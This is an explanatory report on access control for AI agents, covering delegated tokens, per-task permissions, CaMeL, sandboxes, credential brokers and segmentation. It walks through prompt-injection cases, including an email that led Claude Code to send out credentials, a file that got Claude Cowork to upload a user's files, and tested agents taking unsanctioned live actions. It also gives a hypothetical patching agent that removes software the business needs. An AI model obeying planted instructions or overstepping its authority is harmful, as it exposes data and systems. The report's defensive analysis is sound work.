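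The language model never needs to see the key or the token. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends a proxy that obtains a short-lived credential for each call and attaches it to the outgoing request. A planted instruction to reveal the token would then fail, because the agent doesn't have it. But Thakker calls a proxy that attaches credentials to whatever the agent sends "a confused deputy waiting for instructions". He also warns against storing a short-lived token beside a refresh token, which can obtain new ones, because a thief who takes both has long-term access.

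### What a thief gets

The token that the ticket agent uses to look up Dana's laptop has six fields.

| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Agent | Marlow's ticket agent |
| User | Dana, in accounts |
| Service | The device-records database |
| Scope | Read one record, that of Dana's laptop |
| Expiry | 10:24, ten minutes after issue |
| Key | The fingerprint of the agent's public key |

This contrasts with a static API key that can read the whole database and that Marlow replaces once a year. The comparison assumes that a thief can look up ten records a second and that the database has one record for each of the 5,000 machines.

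| What the thief has | How long it works | Records the thief can read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Static API key | Six months on average, if nobody notices the theft | 5,000 |
| Ten-minute token for the whole database, with no key binding | At most ten minutes | Up to 5,000 |
| Ten-minute token for Dana's record, with no key binding | At most ten minutes | 1 |
| The ticket agent's token, without its private key | Not at all | 0 |

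In the second row, the token's short lifetime gives little protection. At ten lookups a second, copying 5,000 records takes a little over eight minutes. A thief who took the token halfway through its life could still copy 3,000. Expiry stops a thief from using the token next month, but narrow scope protects much more against fast copying.

The comparison changes if an attacker takes over the agent's program and can request new tokens in its name. The damage then depends largely on whether the identity provider requires a sign-in token from the user. If it does, and 120 people write to the help desk each day, an attacker who controls the agent for a day can read about 120 records, or 2.4% of the total. If the agent can name a user without one, the attacker can read the records of everyone in the company. Marlow would be tempted to let the agent do this if it accepted tickets by email, because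 an email doesn't come with a sign-in token.

### Acting for Dana without posing as her

The identity provider could instead have given the agent a token that identified only Dana. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation. Within some limits, the agent gets all of Dana's rights, and a service that receives the token can't distinguish the agent from her. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token shows that the agent is using some of Dana's rights on her behalf.

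Suppose details of Dana's laptop turn up in a leaked file. Under impersonation, the database log shows that Dana read the record at 10:15, whether she read it herself, the agent read it for her, or an attacker used the agent to read it. Under delegation, the log shows that the ticket agent read the record for Dana. If the log also includes the ticket number, an investigator can open the ticket and look for a planted instruction.

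Microsoft recommends logging the agent, its role and scope, the resource, the action, the time and any user the agent acted for. It also recommends including an identifier that links each tool call to its effects in other systems. An investigator can't tell from a log of the model's replies alone which tools the agent used or what authority it had. NIST's October 2026 principles, as Biometric Update summarises them, also call for a record that the agent can't alter.

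Delegation can also limit what the agent may do. Under Thakker's rule, an agent working for one person can do only what both of them have permission to do. For example, Dana can approve invoices but the ticket agent can't, so an instruction to approve an invoice hidden in her ticket would fail. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, similarly says in MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026) that he wouldn't want to give an agent his own privileges or roles. However, the token-exchange standard leaves the details to each company, so a careless company could issue a delegated token that carries all of Dana's rights.

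Some agents do not act for a particular user. Thakker would let an agent that sorts tickets for the whole business run under its own identity, with permission to read the queue and change only routing and labels. When an agent changes infrastructure for an engineer, he would attach the engineer's identity to the agent's own and separate permission to propose a change from permission to apply it.

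### Binding an agent to its tools

Microsoft would give every agent a named owner, a written purpose and a list of approved tools. Each role would cover a small task, such as creating a draft ticket, and reading and writing would have separate roles. The agent would keep the same identity over time. If it needed more access, it would get it for one task and then return automatically to its basic role.

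At Marlow, the patching agent could have a permanent role that lets it read security notices and the list of machines. It would get permission to instruct the update server only during an approved patching window. If it found a full disk, it could report the problem but couldn't delete old logs to make room, because its list of allowed tools wouldn't include one for that.

Microsoft advises companies that give agents their own identities to review each agent's access regularly, check what its roles allow in combination, and practise disabling it before an emergency. Disabling an agent must also cancel its credentials and tokens, since a copied token could otherwise still work after the agent is disabled.

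### More detailed permissions

In basic OAuth, the scope is a short label, such as "read records", that doesn't specify whose records. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, replace the label with a structured description that can specify the action and the exact resource. The ticket agent needs something like this to request access to Dana's record alone. In the Biometric Update article on user authority, an employee confirms one request to view one dashboard. The system accepts that request only once, and a different dashboard or a higher level of access requires a new confirmation.

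Permissions can become less specific when agents call other agents. Suppose the ticket agent asks a second agent to check Dana's warranty, and that agent queries the purchasing system. Permit.io's *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires* explains that the last service often receives only the credential of the agent that called it, without the original user's limits. The purchasing system might therefore return every order in the company. Transaction Tokens are meant to carry the original context along the whole chain, which shows each service that the work began with Dana and concerned one laptop. The design is meant to let permissions shrink at each step but never grow.

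AuthZEN is a standard way for a service to request a decision from a policy engine. The request specifies who wants to act, what they want to do, what they want to do it to, and the circumstances. In the simplest case, the engine returns yes or no. The common format lets the database, the update server and the device manager use the same engine, although all three then depend on it. Otherwise, Marlow might have to write the same rule separately for each.

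### When every permission is valid

The main objection comes from a reader who commented on NIST's August post that a company can lose track of whether an agent is doing what somebody authorised it to do, even when every identity is known and each authorisation is valid. The PCQuest article describes the same problem with a manipulated agent: "The application sees a valid identity making an authorized request."

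Suppose Marlow tells its patching agent to close a flaw in a file-compression component on 40 servers by Friday. The patch fails on six of them, so the agent removes the component from those six. It has permission to remove software because some patches require removing the old version first. This eliminates the flaw, but Marlow's dispatch system needs the component, and lorries stop leaving the depot. The right agent made all six removals, using a valid token, on machines it had permission to change.

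Tests have produced more serious examples. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. One agent tried to contribute malicious code to a public software project. The sandbox already allowed more than the testers intended, so the agents didn't have to escape it.

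NIST's staff could fairly reply that this is the old problem of broad access, and that tighter permissions would have blocked at least some of those actions. But it is hard to know in advance how tight permissions should be when the agent chooses its own steps. One response is to set new permissions for each task.

Another approach is to check authorisation at every action instead of only when the agent signs in. Microsoft recommends that each tool and service recheck the agent's role and scope on every call, even if the program coordinating the work has already done so. Because an AuthZEN query can include the circumstances of an action, the rules can be more detailed. For example, Marlow could refuse to remove a component that other software uses, or allow no more than two removals an hour. Repeated checks also make it quicker to stop an agent. Once a technician withdraws the patching agent's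 role, a gateway that gets a fresh decision for each request will refuse the next one, even if the agent's token is valid for another eight minutes.

These checks would have saved the dispatch system if somebody had thought of the rule beforehand. But they can't show why the agent made a request, because a policy engine normally receives the proposed action without the security notice or planted text that led the model to propose it. The company could require the agent to state a purpose for each request, but a hijacked agent could state a plausible one. A ticket number from a separate system is better evidence, though it shows only that the ticket exists, not that the action serves it.

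Permitted actions can also cause harm in combination. An agent may have good reason to read a customer file and good reason to send email, but it could use both permissions to send the file to a stranger. The file server and the mail server would each receive one ordinary request. A shared engine that recorded each agent's actions could block outside email after an agent had read customer data, but the rule would also stop an agent from emailing a customer the answer to a question.

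Some critics think comparing agents' identities with human ones is misleading. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports on a group at the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation. The group had planned to extend its existing risk framework to agents but decided that agents needed a separate one. Agents can exist for only seconds, and people can copy them in large numbers. The group also warns of "identity drift", in which an agent's abilities change while its permissions stay the same.

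SPIFFE handles short lives and copies fairly well, because SPIRE can issue a separate certificate to each running copy. Identity drift is harder to handle, because SPIRE checks the ticket agent's program on Marlow's server, but the language model runs on another company's computers. That company could replace the model, and the agent would still get the same certificate and permissions.

### Where the NIST project stands

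The project is still some way from a finished guide. Booth and colleagues published their concept paper on 5 February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. It drew more than 600 responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's listing for a session on the feedback. The post on old identity failures followed in August. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, set out ten principles for agent identity.

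*Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a project page from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), says that a summary of the comments is now on an online resource hub and that the centre accepts feedback on a rolling basis. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires US federal agencies to use instead of "AI".

The concept paper limited the first phase to agents inside enterprises, where a company controls both the agent and the systems it uses, and left out agents from untrusted outside sources. Biometric Update reports that NIST now plans demonstrations in enterprise and consumer settings, followed by a practice guide with working examples built from commercial products.

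NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles. One gap is how a token names the agent. In the April 2026 draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness finds that existing standards do this inconsistently, so companies have to rely on proprietary conventions. The draft proposes separate fields for the user who gave permission, the agent using it and the software registered with the identity provider. Without shared fields like these, Marlow's database might record Dana and the ticket agent correctly while another supplier's system recorded only one of them.

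## The view that permissions should be granted for each task

Marlow's ticket agent needs a device record to answer one request and a warranty date to answer another. A role that covers every ticket therefore gives the agent more access than it needs for almost any single ticket. Critics of standing roles want software to work out new permissions for each request from its text.

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out the principle of least privilege. It also recommended denying access by default, so that somebody has to justify each permission. But Saltzer and Schroeder warned that changing permissions while programs are running adds a lot of complexity. For example, to find out whether a user can open a file, one also has to check whether that user can change the list of people who may open it.

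Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents*, think this complexity is worth accepting. They want an agent's permissions to depend on its purpose and what the user currently wants, instead of staying at a fixed minimum. An agent that may delete files for some tasks should lose that permission when a user asks it for creative writing.

### The rule applied to one ticket

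Under this view, an agent gets a permission only if it appears on four lists:

permissions for the task = agent's role ∩ company policy ∩ user's own rights ∩ needs of the task

The symbol ∩ means keeping only what both lists contain. Cloudflare proposes nearly the same rule. Its software would calculate the result when the task starts and treat it as the agent's maximum access. The agent could use less but could get more only through a newly authorised task.

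Suppose Dana writes that her laptop's battery lasts less than an hour and asks whether the machine is still under warranty. Marlow's help-desk software can perform 12 kinds of action.

| List applied | Permissions it removes | Permissions left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 12 |
| The ticket agent's role | Erase a laptop; approve an invoice | 10 |
| Company policy | Reset a password; email an outside supplier | 8 |
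| Dana's own rights | Install software; read staff home addresses | 6 |
| Needs of the task | Call in a technician; order a spare part | 4 |

The agent can still read the ticket, the device record and the warranty record, and reply to Dana. The two record permissions also get narrower. The agent's role covers all 5,000 machines, but Dana may see only the records of her own laptop and desktop, and the ticket concerns only the laptop.

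Administrators already keep the information for the first three lists in databases. The task's needs are harder to establish because a person or program has to work them out from Dana's sentence.

### How well software can judge what a task needs

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, published in September 2026 by the independent researcher Halil Burak Noyan, tested this on an invented company with six departments. The company had 600 written tasks, each labelled with the fewest permissions it needed from a list of 15. Noyan scored each permission by risk, from one point for the least dangerous to three for the most, for a total of 31 points.

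The system had three layers. A role ceiling listed the permissions each department could ever use. A classifier read the task and predicted which permissions it needed, with a higher confidence threshold for dangerous permissions than for harmless ones. Finally, a set of rules removed certain risky pairs of permissions. The classifier was a small language model that Noyan trained on 500 of the tasks in about 14 minutes. The other 100 tasks served as the test.

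| Method | Risk-weighted access removed | Tasks missing a needed permission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grant all 15 permissions | 0% | 0% |
| Role ceiling alone | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier alone | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role ceiling and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three layers | 84.4% | 23% |

The 84.4% figure overstates the benefit because it counts every permission removed, including those the task needed. A system that granted nothing would score 100%. But the classifier was fairly accurate about what it granted, leaving an average of 4.9 points of access per task, of which only about 0.5 were unnecessary. Many companies already use roles, so the reduction from the role ceiling is probably more informative. The classifier removed 78% of the access that the ceiling had left.

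The main drawback is blocked work. If Marlow's 120 daily tickets followed the same pattern, the agent would lack a permission it needed on about 28 of them and would have to ask for help or give up. The test covered only 100 tasks, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 16% to 32%.

Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for a usable system. It should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they needed, and at least 90% of the permissions it granted should be necessary, averaged across the 15 types. No version met both. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model that Noyan gave six examples, left only 11% of tasks without a needed permission, but it granted at least one unnecessary permission in 42% of all tasks. The small classifier granted unnecessary permissions in 23% of tasks at the same settings.

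Better models may not fix all of this. Permission to read the database accounted for about a third of the risk-weighted excess, partly because it covered both harmless lookups and confidential records. Splitting it into several permissions would help. The missing permissions were spread across 12 types, so they have no equally simple remedy.

The test also had no attackers and no working agent. The tasks were synthetic and benign, and the classifier had been trained on the same six departments used in the test.

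*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) tested what happens when an attacker hijacks an agent. Five small models worked through 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments, and read planted instructions along the way. Hagverdiyev sent each resulting request to a service twice, once under broad permissions and once under task-specific permissions. Under broad permissions, 8.9% to 37.8% of decisions led to harmful actions, depending on the model. Under task-specific permissions, none did, and the service did not refuse any request that the task allowed.

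The models were equally easy to fool in both conditions, but the service rejected the harmful requests. But Hagverdiyev had written the correct permissions for each scenario by hand. Together, the two experiments suggest that enforcing narrow permissions is much easier than deriving them from a sentence.

### Permissions that are dangerous together

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) against what he considers the worst combination of permissions for one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can plant an instruction in the content to make the agent send out the data. Even loading an image can provide the outside channel, because the image's web address can carry stolen text.

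Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act without a person's approval or some other reliable check. Meta's last property is broader than Willison's because it also covers attacks that delete files or make payments instead of stealing data.

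The rule makes combinations of permissions much easier to review. Fifteen permissions form 105 pairs and 455 groups of three, too many to judge individually. With the rule, a reviewer can label each permission once, and software can check whether a session has all three properties.

At Marlow, the patching agent has all three, because it reads notices from the internet, has access to servers and changes them. The company could restrict it to notices from a few trusted suppliers, but an intruder at one of those suppliers could still reach the agent. Meta acknowledges that an agent that satisfies the rule can still make mistakes, and that people may approve a request without reading it.

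The timing of such a rule also matters. Noyan's rules removed one permission from a risky pair before work began. They added nothing when the classifier was working, because it never granted a forbidden pair. Without the classifier, the rules cut three departments' access by 11.5% to 13.6%, but also blocked 57 legitimate tasks. Of those tasks, 56 never needed both permissions. The rules blocked them because of what the department could do rather than what the task involved.

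Noyan suggests waiting until an agent that has used one permission tries to use the other, but did not test this. Cloudflare's proposal is similar. When a task reads protected data, the software closes specified outside channels before it passes the data to the model, and they stay closed until the task ends. In Cloudflare's example, a finance agent can open support cases with a payment company until it reads the settlement report. After that, it can only read two ledgers and post a fixed-format summary to its own finance team. A planted instruction to attach the account history to a support case would then fail, but a legitimate support case would also require a new task.

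### CaMeL

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that builds on CaMeL, describes the design's main parts. Suppose Dana asks an agent to find the delivery date in a supplier's email and send it to her manager.

1. A planning model sees Dana's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts a date and sends that date to the manager.
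2. A separate model reads the email and returns the date. It can't give instructions to the planning model.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels each value with its source and the people who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those labels against the company's policy.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to send out the customer list, the planning model never receives that instruction, but the attacker can still supply a false delivery date. The labels matter more if Dana asks the agent to send a contract to the address given in the email, because the attacker can change the address even though the plan is correct. The interpreter labels the address as coming from outside, so a policy can forbid sending the contract there.

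*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts CaMeL with a sandbox that permits email. A hijacked agent in that sandbox could send confidential data in an ordinary-looking message, while CaMeL would check where the data came from.

Later tests support the security claim. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked every attack in its reruns when the policy checks were on, but became much less useful. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. Two other attacks succeeded on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program to do whatever the file requested, which defeated the separation. The paper's own design, Randori, achieved near-perfect security without the loss of usefulness.

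A fixed plan also suits some tasks better than others. *AgentDyn* (2026) used 60 open-ended tasks in which agents had to revise their plans and follow helpful instructions from third parties. Agents using CaMeL or other defences that depend on an initial plan completed far fewer of these tasks. The planning model must also be given the format of each tool's output in advance, because it writes the program before any results are available. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes this as a modest, one-time documentation job.

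Agents that operate a computer through its screen raise further difficulties. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a version of CaMeL for such agents processed 1.88 times as much text as an unprotected agent. It remained vulnerable to fake cookie notices, because clicking a cookie notice can be a legitimate part of the plan.

CaMeL would probably suit Marlow's ticket agent, which handles similar requests with a few familiar tools. It fits the patching agent less well, because that agent's next step often depends on what it finds on a server.

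### Goals that do not name their needs

The instruction to close a flaw on 40 servers by Friday leaves out the fact that six have full disks. No classifier could infer that from the text, so it would have to either let the agent delete logs on every server or leave it stuck on six. The follow-up request in Christodorescu and colleagues' GitLab example raises a similar problem, because the agent has read untrusted text by then. Clearing the agent's memory before setting new permissions is safe but discards useful work.

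One answer is to divide the goal into smaller tasks. The patching agent could begin with permission only to inspect the 40 servers. Based on its report, one new task would be to patch the 34 servers that are ready, and another, which an engineer approves, would be to clear old logs on the other six. This takes longer, but it makes clear which permissions each task needs.

An agent can also divide a task among other agents and set their permissions. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trained a model to do this. In a case about a disputed boundary, the model gave separate agents for satellite images, survey data and legal documents only the tools and files each one required, and they still completed the task. That is a single case, and models without such training do less well. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites evidence that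 even leading models withhold access a task needs while granting access it doesn't need.

A company can learn from these errors. Cloudflare would compare the permissions for each type of task with logs of what agents used and what the system refused. A person would then decide whether to change the permissions for future tasks. Cloudflare wouldn't automate that decision, because an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looked routine.

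### Tampering with the task

Noyan acknowledges that the classifier will grant too much if an attacker alters the task description. In Dana's case, the other three lists limit the damage. Even if hidden text in her ticket led the classifier to approve every permission, the agent would still have only six of the 12 and could read the records of only two machines. The protection is much weaker for an agent with a broad role, such as the patching agent.

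Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Beyond OAuth* that the user sign the task so that the agent can't change it. Each permission would cover an exact operation, such as sending $100 to Bob.

In their example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account. Each bank receives the signed request and uses its own language model to translate it into code. Ordinary software then uses that code to work out the exact call the bank should expect. Citi returns a signed balance of $1,200. Chase checks Citi's signature, divides the balance by four, and accepts a payment of $300 to Citi. If the agent tries to send $301, or to pay anyone else, Chase asks the user first.

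The system accepted all 100 honest tasks in the test and referred all 634 altered requests to the user. That is more precise than Noyan's classifier, but Sharma and colleagues assume that the task is unambiguous and that the user has read it carefully. Every service involved also needs a language model and access to the task's text. A signature wouldn't help if Dana pasted a supplier's message into her ticket without noticing a hidden instruction, because she would be signing the instruction too. Marlow would need to keep pasted material separate from her request and exclude it when working out permissions.

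### Who writes the policy

Somebody still has to decide which permissions a task should have. If the agent's own model decides, a planted instruction could persuade it to grant itself more access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes this circularity as a structural weakness and discusses three ways to reduce it. The user could approve a readable list of permissions, though this takes effort. The company could approve templates for common tasks in advance, which are easier to check but less flexible. Researchers might also develop a way to translate ordinary language into permissions with mathematical guarantees, but nobody has done so yet.

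Templates look like the most practical choice for repetitive work. Cloudflare points out that a company needs only one for each type of task, however often agents perform it. Marlow's help desk receives about 30,000 tickets a year, but most probably fall into a few dozen types. If 40 templates covered 90% of them, technicians would have to handle the 12 tickets a day that no template covered, compared with the 28 a day that would lack a permission at Noyan's error rate. Choosing the right template would still require some interpretation, but a wrong choice could grant only the permissions in another approved template.

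Templates don't settle whose permissions should apply when several people share an agent. Suppose a team agent summarises a discussion using revenue figures that Alice can see but Bob can't, and Bob then asks it a question. If the agent uses only the access they share, it becomes less useful to Alice. If it reuses an answer it prepared for her, it may reveal the figures to Bob. Cloudflare knows of no widely used system that fully solves this, and suggests that companies keep each person's work separate or limit the agent to what everyone in the group can see.

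## The view that limits belong in the network and the runtime

Permissions for each task limit what an agent can ask a service to do. But many agents also write and run programs, and a program can read a stray password file or open a network connection without going through a service. NVIDIA's testers therefore want controls outside the agent that work the same way no matter what anyone has told the model. Some of these controls belong in the network and others in the runtime, the software that starts the agent and carries out its actions.

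A test described in Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* supports this view. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher sent a colleague an ordinary-looking email with instructions to paste into Claude Code, the company's programming agent. One step told Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the agent's own user, so the model had little basis for treating them as an attack. Blocking the outbound request or keeping the file out of the agent's reach would have stopped the theft, however convincing the email was.

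Better models reduce the risk but don't remove it. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, planted instructions succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time in single attempts and 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. Anyone who can email Marlow's help desk could make that many attempts.

Researchers have reached the same position from two older fields. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to an untrusted user of a shared computer. An operating system doesn't rely on its users to leave each other's files alone, and an agent's runtime shouldn't rely on the model to stay within its limits.

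In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) start from a rule of network design: leave a job to the machines at either end of a connection if they can do it completely. An agent that an attacker can manipulate can't reliably block its own leaks, so the paper proposes giving that job to the network. Each agent would get a sidecar, a separate program that handles all its traffic, and the company would keep the rules on a system the agent can't reach. The agent would start with no access and receive narrow permissions that the company could withdraw.

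### Types of sandbox

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much the agent shares with the host machine. The kernel matters most, because programs have to go through it to open files and network connections.

| Sandbox | How it confines the agent | What can still get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted process | The machine's kernel limits one program and everything that program starts | Attacks on the kernel; misuse of permitted files and addresses |
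| Container | The agent gets its own view of files and processes but shares the kernel | Attacks on the kernel; misuse of shared folders |
| Container with gVisor | A second kernel, running as an ordinary program, handles the agent's requests | Attacks on gVisor; misuse of shared folders |
| Virtual machine | The agent gets its own kernel on simulated hardware | Attacks on the hypervisor, which runs the virtual machines; misuse of shared folders |

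A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly and gives the agent its own kernel, with less overhead than an ordinary virtual machine.

Mandatory access control adds rules inside the kernel. Normally the owner of a file decides who may open it, so an agent running under Omar's account can open Omar's login keys. Under mandatory access control, an administrator can forbid the agent's program from reading those keys, and neither Omar nor the agent can lift the ban. Linux also has a lighter feature called Landlock, which lets a launcher restrict an agent before starting it. Neither mechanism helps if the agent misuses a file it needs for its work, and an attacker who controls the kernel can get around both.

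The program that enforces the rules needs protection too. NVIDIA's OpenShell, a runtime for agents, gives each agent a supervisor that checks every connection the agent requests and opens the permitted ones itself. If the agent and supervisor run in separate containers on one machine, an agent that takes over the shared kernel can take over the supervisor and change the rules.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent and the supervisor in separate virtual machines. Processor features prevent each virtual machine's private memory from being read by the other or by the host machine. The agent's virtual machine has no network card or disk of its own, only a network channel and a file channel that both lead to the supervisor. So even an agent with complete control of its virtual machine would have to go through the supervisor for every file and connection. It could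 still misuse a service the rules allow, which the paper excludes from its guarantees.

### Files and network together

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox has to limit both file and network access. If only file access is limited, an agent can still send out any login key it can read. If only network access is limited, the agent can change the files that control its sandbox to get onto the network.

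Claude Code's sandbox uses operating system features to limit the agent's file and network access. By default, the agent can write only in its working folder. Its internet traffic must go through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each destination against a list and asks the user about new ones. The limits also cover any program the agent starts. Because the agent can work freely within these limits, Anthropic's staff saw 84% fewer permission requests.

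An agent restricted to a permitted folder can still get outside it. The folder may contain a link to a file elsewhere, so the sandbox has to follow the link before deciding whether to allow access. The agent can also write a settings file that another program later runs with wider rights. NVIDIA recommends letting agents write only to places from which nothing will run.

Outside researchers found a related weakness in Claude Code, which read a project's settings file at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the project. An attacker could put a command in that file, and Claude Code would run it before the user had answered. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the settings.

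### Default-deny egress

An egress allowlist blocks all outbound connections except those to approved destinations. This stops a reverse shell, in which a hijacked machine connects out to an attacker and accepts commands over that connection. NVIDIA's testers found that exploiting agents with these limits was slower and less reliable, because the testers had to keep working through the model.

An agent can still do harm over a permitted connection. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can connect only to a short list of allowed addresses. One of them is Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. Outside researchers reported a case in which a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Following the instructions, Claude read other files in the folder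 and uploaded them to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list.

Anthropic now regards each allowlist entry as permission for everything that can be done at that address. Its new proxy only passes requests that carry the token issued to the virtual machine they came from, so an attacker's key no longer works.

More detailed rules can help in other cases. Marlow could let an agent read pages from a supplier's website but not submit forms to it. *Sandlock* (2026), a paper on a lightweight Linux sandbox, notes that the existing tools it compares don't have such rules built in.

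Tran and colleagues acknowledge that even detailed rules can't stop an agent from putting a customer list in an email it is allowed to send. Their sidecar would apply fixed rules to clear cases and send the rest to a second checker, which would consider the task, the type of data and the recipient. It could allow the message, remove part of it, block it or ask a person. They admit that an attacker might fool the checker too, by manipulating the information the agent supplies about the task. They present the design as a starting point for research and give no measurements.

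### Credentials held by a broker

The proxy that Thakker recommends for attaching credentials to an agent's requests is a credential broker. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the company's move to this arrangement. Anthropic used to run the code that Claude wrote in the same container as the credentials, so a planted instruction could expose them just by getting Claude to search the container. The company now keeps tokens for outside services in a vault. To use one of these services, Claude calls a proxy, which identifies the session, fetches the right token and makes the call.

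Narrower tokens would have been an easier fix, but Anthropic points out that this relies on guessing what a model can't do with a limited token, and models keep improving.

OpenShell gives the agent a fake key, which the supervisor replaces with the real one in requests to approved addresses. Programs that require a key can therefore run unmodified, but a website that repeats the request in its reply could reveal the real key to the agent.

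Thakker warns that any broker can become a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its own access. The broker therefore has to check what each request does. For example, when Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, a proxy lets it upload code changes only to the branch set for that session.

### Logs the agent cannot edit

An agent that can edit its own log can hide what it did. Anthropic keeps the record of each session outside both the sandbox and the program that runs the model. Airlock's supervisor goes further and sends its records to an outside ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. The supervisor delays each new encrypted web connection until the ledger has stored the record. If an intruder later takes over the supervisor as well, the earlier entries survive.

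Logs help investigators after an attack but don't stop it, and they may not reveal it. Anthropic says that when a planted instruction leads an agent to misuse a permitted service, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

### Tests on four agents

Pirch and colleagues tested 16 attacks on four open-source personal assistants. OpenClaw, the original, has no sandbox by default. IronClaw is a security-focused rewrite, Nanobot is a small version, and NemoClaw is NVIDIA's package for running OpenClaw inside a sandbox. The attacks came from someone who could message the agent or from a malicious add-on. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. The table omits attacks that didn't apply to a particular agent.

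| Aim of the attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run injected or downloaded commands | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Cross between users, add-ons or memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Reach protected files, settings or credentials | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Contact outsiders | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Alter logs or evade an audit | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |

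The comparison between OpenClaw and NemoClaw is the most informative, because both run the same agent. NemoClaw's sandbox cut successful attacks on protected files, settings and credentials from five to one. It did nothing to isolate users from each other, because the same model still received text from different users and tools. All four agents let one user read another's data.

These results depend on the settings. Pirch and colleagues mostly used the recommended defaults, and an expert could have configured some of the agents more strictly. But companies often rely on defaults too, and small gaps let an attacker change IronClaw's settings.

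### Segmentation by workload

A sandbox confines an agent on its own machine, while segmentation limits which other machines the agent can contact. CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025) distinguishes broad zones from much smaller ones. Marlow might use broad zones to separate its laptops from its servers, or microsegmentation to let each server contact only the few others it needs.

Older firewall rules identify machines by network address. This works poorly for agents, because an agent's container may run for only a few minutes and get a different address each time it starts. Segmentation by workload identity uses the program's certificate instead. A rule might allow the patching agent to contact the update server wherever the two are running, and an intruder who took over the agent's old address would not gain its access.

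Companies can enforce these rules in several places, and CISA expects most to need a combination.

| Place of enforcement | Advantage | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network equipment | Uses existing devices and can protect old machines | Sees less of which user or program is involved |
| Software on each machine | Follows laptops outside the office | Needs installing and maintaining everywhere, and may not run on old or specialised equipment |
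| Container platform | Fits the way teams already release software | May work with only one platform |
| Hypervisor | Resembles familiar network rules | May work with only one hypervisor |
| Cloud provider | Can fit closely with cloud programs and accounts | May work with only one provider |

### Agyn, a complete design

Benkovich and Valkov (2026), in *Agyn*, describe an open-source platform that combines several of these layers. If Marlow ran its ticket agent on Agyn, a message from Dana would go through these steps:

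1. Dana's message arrives, and a program called the orchestrator starts a fresh copy of the agent for her conversation. It also requests a new certificate for that copy.
2. The agent runs in one container, and each tool server, a program that gives the agent access to a tool, runs in another. The containers have separate files and processes and share only an internal network connection.
3. The orchestrator puts the database password only in the container of the tool that looks up device records. The agent asks the tool for Dana's record, and the tool signs in to the database.
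4. When the agent needs one of the platform's own services, its connection goes over a private network that checks the certificate before the service receives any data. Rules specify which services this agent may contact, and each service along the chain learns which agent made the request.
5. Another set of rules decides who can read the conversation. Dana can because she is taking part in it.
6. After five idle minutes, the orchestrator shuts the agent down and deletes its network identity. Dana's conversation and the agent's files remain for next time.

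A hijacked agent in this design couldn't read the database password, and a compromised tool couldn't read the agent's files or those of other tools. But the agent could still request any record the tool would return, so Marlow would need to limit the tool as well. An instruction planted in the saved files could also carry over to the next copy of the agent.
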